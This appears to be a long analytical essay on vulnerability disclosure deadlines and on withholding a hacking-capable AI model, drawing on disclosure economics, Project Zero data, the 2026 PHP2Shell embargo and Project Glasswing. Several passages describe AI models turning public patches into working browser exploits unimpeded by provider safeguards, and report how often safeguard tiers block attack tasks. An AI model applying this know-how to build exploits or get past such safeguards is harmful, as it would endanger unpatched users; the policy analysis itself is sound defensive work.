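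They also find that setting a deadline gets harder when several vendors share a flaw, as happens when many products use the same piece of code. Suppose two vendors like those in the example share one, and the first bears a quarter of its customers' losses and the second a tenth. The first should get 51 days and the second 77, but the coordinator can publish only once. Publishing on day 51 costs $5.8 million across both vendors, because the second leaves its customers exposed for almost four weeks. Publishing on day 77 costs $4.2 million, so the slower vendor sets the timetable for both, and the first vendor's customers wait almost four weeks longer than they need to. The first vendor can't release its patch early, because attackers could study it and then attack the second vendor's customers.

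### Users who don't update

For many users, the danger begins when a patch is released, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. The simple version of the model leaves this out and assumes the patch ends the danger. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, include it in a model where the vendor decides how much to invest in security and whether to disclose flaws by releasing updates. They argue that installing an update is about equally inconvenient for most users, since it usually means shutting down and restarting, whereas the damage from an attack varies a great deal. Users with little to lose therefore don't install updates, and disclosure makes them easier to attack. A law that forces vendors to disclose flaws does not necessarily make society better off.

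Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, adds a hacker who attacks only when an attack is profitable. The hacker can search for an unknown flaw, which costs money and succeeds with probability δ. Once the vendor releases an update, the hacker can instead, at no cost, reverse-engineer it and attack everyone who has not installed it. A user with a stake of *w* gets *wv* from the software if there is no attack and loses *wD* if there is one, while installing the update costs *c*. If the hacker is certain to exploit the flaw that the update fixes, a user installs the update when *w*(*v* + *D*) is greater than *c*.

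If searching costs more than the hacker can expect to gain, secrecy is best. The hacker gives up and nobody comes to harm, whereas an update would hand over the flaw for free. If searching pays, but only as long as there is no update to exploit, then releasing the update is better when:

*N* + *nc*/(*v* + *D*) < δ*W*

*N* is the combined stake of the users who won't install the update, *n* is the number of users who will, and *W* is everyone's combined stake. Leaving aside the cost of installing, if hackers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw on their own, the vendor should release the update as long as the users who won't install it hold less than 30% of the total stake.

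When searching takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even after an update, the hacker sometimes searches and sometimes attacks the users who haven't updated. Secrecy can still be the better policy if enough users don't update. Canann concludes that secrecy can be the best policy however much effort searching takes, while disclosure can be best only when searching takes little enough effort.

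Many users don't update. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, and in May the attack infected more than 300,000 systems in 150 countries. That summer, hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax and compromised 145.5 million American accounts, using a flaw for which a patch had been available since March 7. Both cases, which Canann discusses, show how much damage a patched flaw can do, but they don't show that the patch helped the attackers. The WannaCry attackers had code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

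Canann also analyses Microsoft's decision to charge for updates to Windows 7 from January 2020, on the theory that hackers would have to pay too. The fee most clearly deters a hacker when it exceeds everything the hacker could steal from all users combined, but it's hard to imagine anyone else paying that much.

The case for secrecy depends on the assumption that searching for flaws takes hackers a lot of effort. That was reasonable in 2019. Canann cites the security company Symantec, which found that only 27% of the 140 targeted attack groups it tracked had ever used a previously unknown flaw. Landolt and colleagues assume instead that AI is driving the effort of searching towards zero. If hackers are almost certain to find a flaw anyway, δ is close to one, and even an update that half of all users ignore is worth releasing.

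### Withholding a model instead of a flaw

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for disclosure deadlines to work, all of which AI makes harder to meet. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before attackers find it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers turn it into an attack.

A deadline also saves less when attackers rediscover the flaw faster. Suppose attackers in the worked example need an average of 20 days to find the flaw instead of 200. The vendor then patches on day 51 even without a deadline, because it expects attacks so soon. The best deadline is 49 days, and it saves only about $140,000 compared with secrecy, down from about $470,000. A patch on day 28 would be best for society, but no deadline can get this vendor to patch that early. Making patching itself faster and cheaper is more useful at that point,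 and giving defenders a capable model early is supposed to do that.

However, the deadline model assumes that the vendor can start on a flaw immediately, and an AI model finds many flaws at once. A vendor that receives 200 reports and fixes five a week needs 40 weeks to fix them all, and a deadline that speeds up one patch delays another. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats the problem as a queue. AI multiplies the rate at which reports of real flaws arrive by *k*, but the organisation has a limited capacity to fix them. Once *k* is large enough that arrivals exceed that capacity, the backlog grows for as long as the imbalance lasts. An overloaded team also gets worse at picking out the dangerous flaws, so these wait behind trivial ones.

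In Faghani's simulation of a network with a few highly connected hubs, AI finds flaws eight times as fast as before. An index of the resulting damage ends at 0.66 if organisations double their repair capacity, 0.83 if they instead isolate their systems from one another, and 0.62 if they do both. The paper's abstract suggests that isolation can help more than faster repair in such networks, but in these results doubling repair capacity reduces damage more. Because the inputs are assumptions, these figures are less useful than the threshold at which reports arrive faster than defenders can act on them. A withholding period helps less if defenders spend it above that threshold.

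There is some evidence that large companies can keep up. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied the large American firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model, and vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. But the data may miss part of the backlog, because Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk also can't observe whether users installed the patches, which is the step that worried Choi and colleagues.

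A coordinator usually deals with one vendor or a handful, and each gets the protected period. A developer that withholds a model chooses which defenders get early access. For everyone else, the later release is closer to instant disclosure, because they get the tool on the same day as attackers. The firms outside Glasswing got some indirect help, because independent researchers, who also had no access to Mythos Preview, moved on to code the model had not reached. Mosk finds that after Glasswing began, people who had searched only the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports about other companies' products rose to about 2.5 times the earlier number.

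Some defenders, such as hospitals, need the pressure of a deadline less than the vendors whose software they run. A hospital that fails to protect its records bears much of the loss itself, so its λ is fairly high, and it's more likely to lack staff than motivation.

These companies will respond to a release date only if they believe it. In the worked example, a vendor that expects the coordinator to give way will plan to patch on day 84. Unless the vendor can suddenly speed up, publishing at the day-51 deadline would then expose customers for 33 days, at a cost of about $3.3 million. Waiting for the patch would cost about $0.9 million, so a coordinator that cared only about this flaw would extend the deadline. Coordinators can keep to their deadlines because they handle many flaws and need the next vendor to take them seriously. A developer releases a major model only a few times a year,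 under different circumstances each time, so it has fewer chances to build a reputation for keeping to its dates.

The developer also has to announce a release date. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, so its partners had no release date to work towards. They disclosed far more flaws anyway, which suggests that access to the model accounts for most of the increase. They may also have expected other developers to catch up, which would have acted as a deadline that Anthropic could not extend.

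## What fixed disclosure windows have achieved

Coordinators have given software vendors disclosure deadlines for more than 25 years, long enough to compare the theory with what vendors and attackers did.

### The main windows

In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a protected period of 45 days, after which it publishes a flaw whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard that many products share.

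Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The deadline drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then hinders victims trying to protect themselves more than it hinders attackers.

The 90-day rule caused a public dispute in January 2015, when Google published a flaw in Windows 8.1 only days before Microsoft released the patch. *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (Grooten, 2015) reports that many people thought this irresponsible. A month later, Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors whose patch would be ready within that time, and stopped publishing flaws at weekends and on public holidays. The grace period seems worthwhile, because only vendors that have nearly finished a patch get it, and in the last section's worked example a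 deadline three weeks too early did far more harm than one almost three weeks too late.

The 90-day window gave vendors time to write a fix but gave users no time to install it. In April 2021 Google Project Zero added 30 days for installation, according to *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* (Paganini, 2021). The team sets out the rule on a policy page that it has since updated (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 89 keeps them secret until day 119. Otherwise, unless the vendor has a grace period, the team publishes the details on day 90, which exposes the vendor's customers immediately.

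The most recent change addresses delays at companies that build on other companies' products. A phone maker, for example, may take a long time to pass on a fix from a chip supplier. Willis (2025), announcing a trial policy for Project Zero, argues that a flaw is fixed only when users have installed the update. Since July 2025, the team has announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor, so that companies using the vendor's product know a fix is coming. The announcements, listed publicly in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), name the vendor, the product and the deadline but give no technical details.

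### Whether vendors patch faster

The best-known study of vendors' behaviour is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing its patch on any day, disclosure would raise that to about 5% and cut the average remaining wait from 50 days to 20. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

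The flaws were not disclosed at random, so part of the difference may come from which ones became public early. The study also measures how vendors respond after a flaw becomes public, while a deadline is supposed to make them act before then, through the threat of publication. A vendor might ignore that threat and still hurry once the flaw is public.

Project Zero counted 1,434 flaws between February 2015 and July 2019. Vendors fixed 1,224 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 174 (12%) during the grace period. The team published the remaining 36 without a patch.

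The grace period figure suggests that vendors time their patches to the deadline. If each flaw still open after day 90 had kept the same average daily chance of being fixed as before, about 11% of all flaws would have remained open at the end of the grace period, but only 2.5% did. This doesn't show whether the deadline sped up slow vendors or let quick ones slow down. In the worked example, a vendor facing a 70-day deadline took all 70 days, although it would have released the patch sooner under a 51-day deadline.

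Vendors also became faster at fixing flaws. Schoen (2022), in *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, reports that the average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so something else must have contributed, perhaps more practice or better tools for shipping updates.

Almost all of this evidence comes from vendors that Project Zero chose to examine, mostly large companies with security staff. It shows that 90 days is enough for them, but it is weaker evidence that 90 days is enough for a small team of volunteers or for a hospital that has to install the patch.

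### How often someone else finds the same flaw

A protected period is safest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the period ends. Two 2017 studies tried to measure the risk that someone else will and got very different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 previously unknown flaws that a private group had collected, along with the code to exploit them. The flaws survived 6.9 years on average before becoming public. Outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year, which at a steady rate would be about 1.4% in 90 days.

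*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and other popular open-source software. It found that 15% to 20% of flaws were found again by someone else within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

Both figures could be right, because they describe different kinds of flaws. The group Ablon and Bogart studied kept flaws that were valuable because others had missed them, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by many people whom companies paid to search the same programs. The Android figure barely rises after day 90, reaching about 21% by day 120. One reason may be that a second discovery tends to come soon after the first, because both people are using the same new technique. Another may be that no one can rediscover a flaw once the vendor has shipped a fix.

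AI should raise the rate at which separate teams find the same flaw, since anyone with the right model can now run much the same search. One example is a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, and on August 11 reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and on August 24 the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The head of OpenAI's cyber research team remembers the timing slightly differently, and says OpenAI and Wiz found the flaw in the weeks after Calif did.

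We can't estimate a rate from this single case, and the searches were not independent, because Calif was working within a programme that OpenAI runs. But if attackers need only 20 days on average, as in one version of the last section's example, they have a 30% chance of discovering a secret within a week and are almost certain to discover it within 90 days.

Hints make flaws even easier to find. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. This makes Project Zero's 2025 policy riskier. Attackers learn little from an announcement that Windows has an unpatched flaw, because Windows is enormous and always has some. But the team's list also includes Dolby Unified Decoder, a much smaller audio decoder. An attacker who reads that entry knows which software to have an agent search and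 how many weeks are left. The policy may still help on balance, since manufacturers get the same warning, but it is less safe now than it was in 2025.

### When the fix reveals the flaw

Project Zero withholds its explanation of a flaw for an extra 30 days, but attackers can already study the patch during that time. The delay therefore protects users only if working out the flaw from the patch is slow, difficult or expensive.

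Open-source projects have a further problem, because their developers often publish a repair in the public code before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested this gap on the Firefox browser with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Using only the information public at the time, the model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user who visited a malicious page could have lost files and passwords. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

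The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. Attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed on October 27 after Epoch reported it. Spending a similar amount on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. In the latest cases, the published fixes were therefore not enough on their own to build an attack, and the next attempt on Firefox should be harder.

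Even so, the result undermines the idea that users have a month. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow and recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can deploy them. This is hard for volunteer projects that review changes in public. It also would not protect closed software for long, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos Preview can work from the finished program, without the source code, on Windows.

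Defenders who use AI to find more flaws also publish more fixes, and each fix may help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped to find. Users who install the update are safer, but those who delay are exposed to attackers who can study the fixes.

### The PHP embargo of October 2026

An embargo is an agreement among everyone who knows of a flaw to keep it secret until a set date. An embargo on the PHP flaws was unusually hard to keep, because PHP is very widely used and a small team maintains it.

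A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the main problem in 2024 while repairing something else. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every repair risked breaking other software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on which risk to take, so work repeatedly stopped for months at a time. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of the work, calls the delay "a structural failure". The repair became the top priority once outsiders showed in August 2026 that attackers could take over servers. This fits the theory that vendors need pressure, although the pressure came more from a demonstrated attack than from a disclosure deadline.

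The fix still took 68 days to finish. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the first proposed fix to September 25, 45 days after the first report, and the finished version, which changed 390 files, to October 18. Strictly applying CERT/CC's standard 45-day period would have made the flaw public on the day the fix was first proposed. The 90-day period would have ended on November 9, about three weeks after the fix was finished.

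The group withheld the details of two flaws and the patch for them ahead of a public release planned for October 22. It gave the patch early to the largest web hosting companies so that they could protect as many sites as possible before then. The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks, until their catalogue numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of October 20. In response, the PHP team moved the release up a day, to October 21, and reserved the right to go earlier still if details of the flaws became public or attacks began (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

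The embargo broke several times during those hours. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack and quickly deleted it, but copies spread. Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages, released versions containing the fix more than six hours before everyone else, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Its chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't withstand scrutiny. Releasing a fix early protects a distributor's own customers but exposes everyone else's, so the temptation to do it grows as an embargo nears its end and its members begin to doubt one another.

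Attackers reacted within hours. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records the first suspicious request to its decoy servers about seven hours after the leak and 16 hours before the patch. Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026) reports that Amazon detected attempts to exploit the flaw four days before the patch, and so before the leak. Someone may have stolen the details or found the flaw independently.

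The leak helped users much less. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of what people should do. The most repeated advice, to switch off a particular setting, helped against only one of the two flaws. An attacker with an AI agent can start from a vague hint and test guesses until one works, whereas someone running a website needs to know exactly what to change.

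Many organisations protected themselves by going offline. The UK took down more than 30 government services, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French government sites also closed temporarily. Arora, Telang and Xu's model treats self-protection as a benefit of disclosure. The shutdowns did provide that benefit, but the public could not use the services while they were offline.

By October 26, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and attackers had broken into a deliberately vulnerable decoy. But there were no reports of the feared mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One security company withdrew its earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

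Later reports are more mixed. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network with ties to the US government. The same day, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted about 209,000 attempts on its sensors in a week, of which two had succeeded, both from one address. The patch produced in ten weeks was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because of the incomplete repair.

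Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concludes that the embargo largely worked, but also that everyone was lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The quiet outcome doesn't settle the question, because early patches for the big hosts, the shutdowns and the difficulty of the attack would each have reduced the harm, and we can't separate their effects. I lean towards Whittaker's view, because the leak shortened the ten-week embargo by only about a day and came when the patch was already finished. The same leak in early September would have left two-thirds of the web exposed with no patch ready.

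### What still supports a 90-day window

Vendors can still repair most individual flaws in 90 days. The PHP team repaired a very awkward one in that time, and the large companies in Mosk's study kept up their usual pace. It is less clear whether teams can meet the deadline when they have to fix many flaws at once. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 flaws and also had to check and reject over 100 other reports, which were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described problems that the team couldn't reproduce.

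Keeping a vulnerability secret until the patch is ready has become less reliable. A small group can still do so for weeks, but more people are searching for vulnerabilities, and a rumour that would once have been harmless may now be enough to help someone find the flaw. The assumption that users have time to install a patch before attackers learn from it has weakened most. For Firefox, an attacker using a model anyone can download could have learned from the patch in under two days.

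Faster rediscovery favours a shorter disclosure window, but a shorter deadline doesn't speed up a repair that touches 390 files, and publishing without a patch is worse when attackers can use the information the same day. Cutting every deadline from 90 days to 30 would therefore be a mistake. It makes more sense to keep a long limit for difficult repairs, bring the date forward when there are signs of attack, and shorten the time between finishing a fix and installing it.

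The better disclosure windows already include conditions for changing the date. Project Zero has one date for ordinary cases and a much earlier one for flaws under attack, and the PHP team's notice of October 20 named the events that could make it release even sooner. Setting conditions beforehand lets a coordinator change the date without appearing to give in to the loudest complaints. A developer withholding an AI model could, for example, state in advance that it will review the release date if someone publishes an equivalent model.

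A withheld model is harder to leak than a flaw. Attackers who heard that PHP had a serious flaw could find it themselves, but attackers who hear that Mythos Preview exists would still have to steal it or build a model that matches it. They can, however, use weaker models to study the patches that result from its work as each one is published. Defenders may therefore have exclusive access to the capability for months but still have only days between publishing a fix and facing an attack based on it.

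The last patches matter most because, if defenders are still shipping them when the developer releases the model, attackers can use the model to work out which flaws the patches fix. A withholding period therefore needs to allow time for defenders to find and fix flaws and then for users to install the final patches.

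## How much time defenders need and how they use it

The time defenders need varies widely. In April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws with help from AI. By November, maintainers of 680 open-source projects had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. AI did much of the searching in both cases, so most of the difference must come from what people did afterwards.

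### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

A defender has to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a fix, test it, ship it, and wait for people to install it. AI has sped up the first step the most. Several organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that the latest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

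Until recently, AI made it harder to confirm flaws. Models produced plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist, and experts needed far longer to refute a report than anyone needed to generate one. Mythos Preview can often prove a flaw is real by writing a working attack. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of its reports of serious flaws in open-source software and found that 90.6% described real flaws.

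People still have to check the flaws that AI models find, and there aren't enough people to do it. Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six. The models are also poor at judging how much a flaw matters. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would treat nearly every flaw as urgent.

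In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out flaws that were taking longer to patch.

Companies can patch their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using a model that was already public. That is over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then.

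AI can write patches, but testing them is harder to rush. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. A bad update can also do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights.

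Companies in the software sector, which have more of the necessary skills than most, take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. AI has probably helped least with installing patches. Anthropic reports that companies are rolling out patched software much more quickly, but its evidence is about how many patches they release, such as a Palo Alto Networks release that contained more than five times as many as usual. A hospital that receives five times as many patches has to test and install them without interrupting care, so it may fall further behind as its suppliers work faster.

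### Project Glasswing from April to October

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with about 50 organisations, including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. It committed up to $100 million in credits for them to use Mythos Preview. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

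On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered industries the first had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But each new member had to meet security requirements before it got access, and the public release came only a week after the announcement. The defenders who probably needed the most time therefore had the shortest head start.

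That release came on June 9, 63 days after the launch, and the software sector takes the same time on average to remediate a single flaw. Anthropic's disclosure window gives vendors 90 days, so a vendor that learned of a flaw on the day Glasswing began could have met its deadline and still finished almost four weeks after the release.

However, the released version, Claude Fable 5, blocks cyber work that could serve either attack or defence, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic therefore released the model's other abilities after nine weeks but kept its hacking abilities restricted. As long as the safeguards hold, defenders keep most of their head start over anyone who depends on Anthropic for those abilities.

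By October, Anthropic had also settled how vetted defenders could get around these blocks, through the three tiers mentioned earlier and set out in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In a test of 50 simulated attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards stopped ordinary users on every task. They stopped users in the basic defensive tier on 46, so that tier lets a defender analyse an attack but rarely carry one out. They blocked none of the tasks in the tier for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34.

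In October, Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. This total doesn't show how many flaws the partners fixed. The best public figures on fixes come from Anthropic's separate scans of open-source software.

### Discoveries outpaced repairs

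*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the counts of reports and patches that Anthropic first published in May. The November figures show the progress maintainers had made on patching.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models, including unconfirmed ones | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
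| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, which is the imbalance in Faghani's queueing model. The number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

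The actual situation is probably better than that. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. Some reports describe bugs that aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some must be wrong. Some maintainers had asked for these unchecked reports, while others had asked Anthropic to slow down.

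VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws. It notes that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629. The figure of 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work. The ledger also marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck had warned that the longer Anthropic held its findings, the more likely others were to discover the same flaws. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers may be able to as well.

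VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws, and it questions whether the discoveries were ever very dangerous. The low count is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But maintainers usually have a patch ready before they publish a flaw, so we can infer little from it about the thousands of flaws that remain secret and unpatched.

Searching is still worthwhile despite the backlog, because the flaws existed before anyone found them. But because of the backlog, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether a withholding period has worked. A better measure is how many of the flaws that attackers could find with the model still lack an installed fix.

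### Mozilla's 423 fixes

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how many flaws a well-prepared team can fix in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing with Mythos Preview, and rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It fixed 423 flaws in all of April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. In 2025 it typically fixed 20 to 30 a month, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

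The withheld model did not find all 423 flaws. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found others with public models or older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash.

Mozilla had also started preparing before it got Mythos Preview. After Anthropic sent it some flaws in February, its engineers built a system that has an AI model search one file at a time for a flaw and write a test that triggers it. The system discards anything it can't reproduce. The engineers then connected it to their existing process for sorting reports and shipping fixes. They developed the system with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, so when Mythos Preview arrived they mostly just had to swap models. A team that began building such a system on the first day of a nine-week head start would have had less of that time to find and fix flaws.

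More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Earlier design work also helped. Mozilla had previously changed part of Firefox to block a whole family of attacks instead of repairing each weakness separately, and its logs showed the AI trying such attacks many times and failing.

Few defenders resemble Mozilla, which controls the code it repairs, employs people to maintain it, and can send updates straight to users. The PHP team took 68 days over one difficult repair. A hospital usually can't repair its own software, so it has to wait for its suppliers to send a fix and then find a safe time to install it. The month Mozilla took is therefore close to the shortest time defenders could plausibly need, and a developer that based its withholding period on Firefox would release much too early for most of them.

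Even Mozilla had not finished fixing flaws in Firefox. It acknowledged in May that more remained, and Epoch AI's attacks on the latest versions of the browser that autumn relied partly on one that Mozilla had not yet fixed.

### Whether Mythos was as capable as advertised

A head start is worth less to defenders if the withheld model is no better than public ones. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He calls Glasswing a fantastic PR move and complains that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details.

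Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately. For exploitation, it combined about 15 tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they saw results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

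The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also provided a lot of money for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access, described earlier, has the same weakness, since access to the model came with credits for using it.

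Curl, a very widely used data-transfer tool, is a useful test of Mythos Preview because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model searched any better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Mythos Preview found far more in Firefox, which Mozilla had also been searching with AI for weeks.

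Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter, and this seems right. If so, defenders can begin most of the search with public models instead of waiting for an invitation, and a developer can withhold the ability to write attacks without hindering them as much. Withholding it would still hinder them somewhat, because a working attack is the best proof that a flaw is real, and without one maintainers have to do more of the checking themselves.

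### Turning access into protection

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that a head start "means nothing if squandered". They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to respond but doesn't cure anyone. In their view, governments and companies should use that time to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools those defenders can use, and distribute the tools.

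Their main concern is what they call trailing-edge organisations, such as hospitals, water companies and ports. Many of these have weak security but have survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had other targets. Cheap AI attackers would change that. Access to a model would not help these organisations much, since they lack the staff to use it and can't easily outbid banks for security experts. Security companies also have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers.

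Ee and Kraprayoon would start with essential services and with the software and equipment that many sectors share. As an example of how to make tools usable, they cite a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on systems to detect and patch flaws in hospitals, including simulated hospitals where developers can test a fix without endangering patients. They propose sending engineers to organisations that can't install such tools themselves.

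They argue mostly by analogy with Covid-19, but Glasswing's figures support their argument, because Anthropic's discoveries multiplied while open-source maintainers remained short of time. Anthropic has since moved in the direction they proposed. In August it began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that defenders already use. Customers receive patches or alerts but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would send engineers to help defend power grids and water systems, and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

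Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic acknowledges infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix". Some of Anthropic's help also creates work for defenders. Its free scanning service for open-source projects delivers reports faster because nobody checks them first, and VulnCheck notes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports.

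OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which predates Glasswing, gives vetted defenders graded access to specialised models, and OpenAI favours admitting more defenders than Anthropic did at first. Its Daybreak initiative puts further resources into defence, and approved teams can use GPT-Daybreak-Blue for tasks such as analysing malware. Johnson reports that both companies have programmes that supply their technology free to businesses and governments for defence. This removes one obstacle for organisations with little money, but Ee and Kraprayoon found in June that neither company had a concrete plan for the organisations that need help most.

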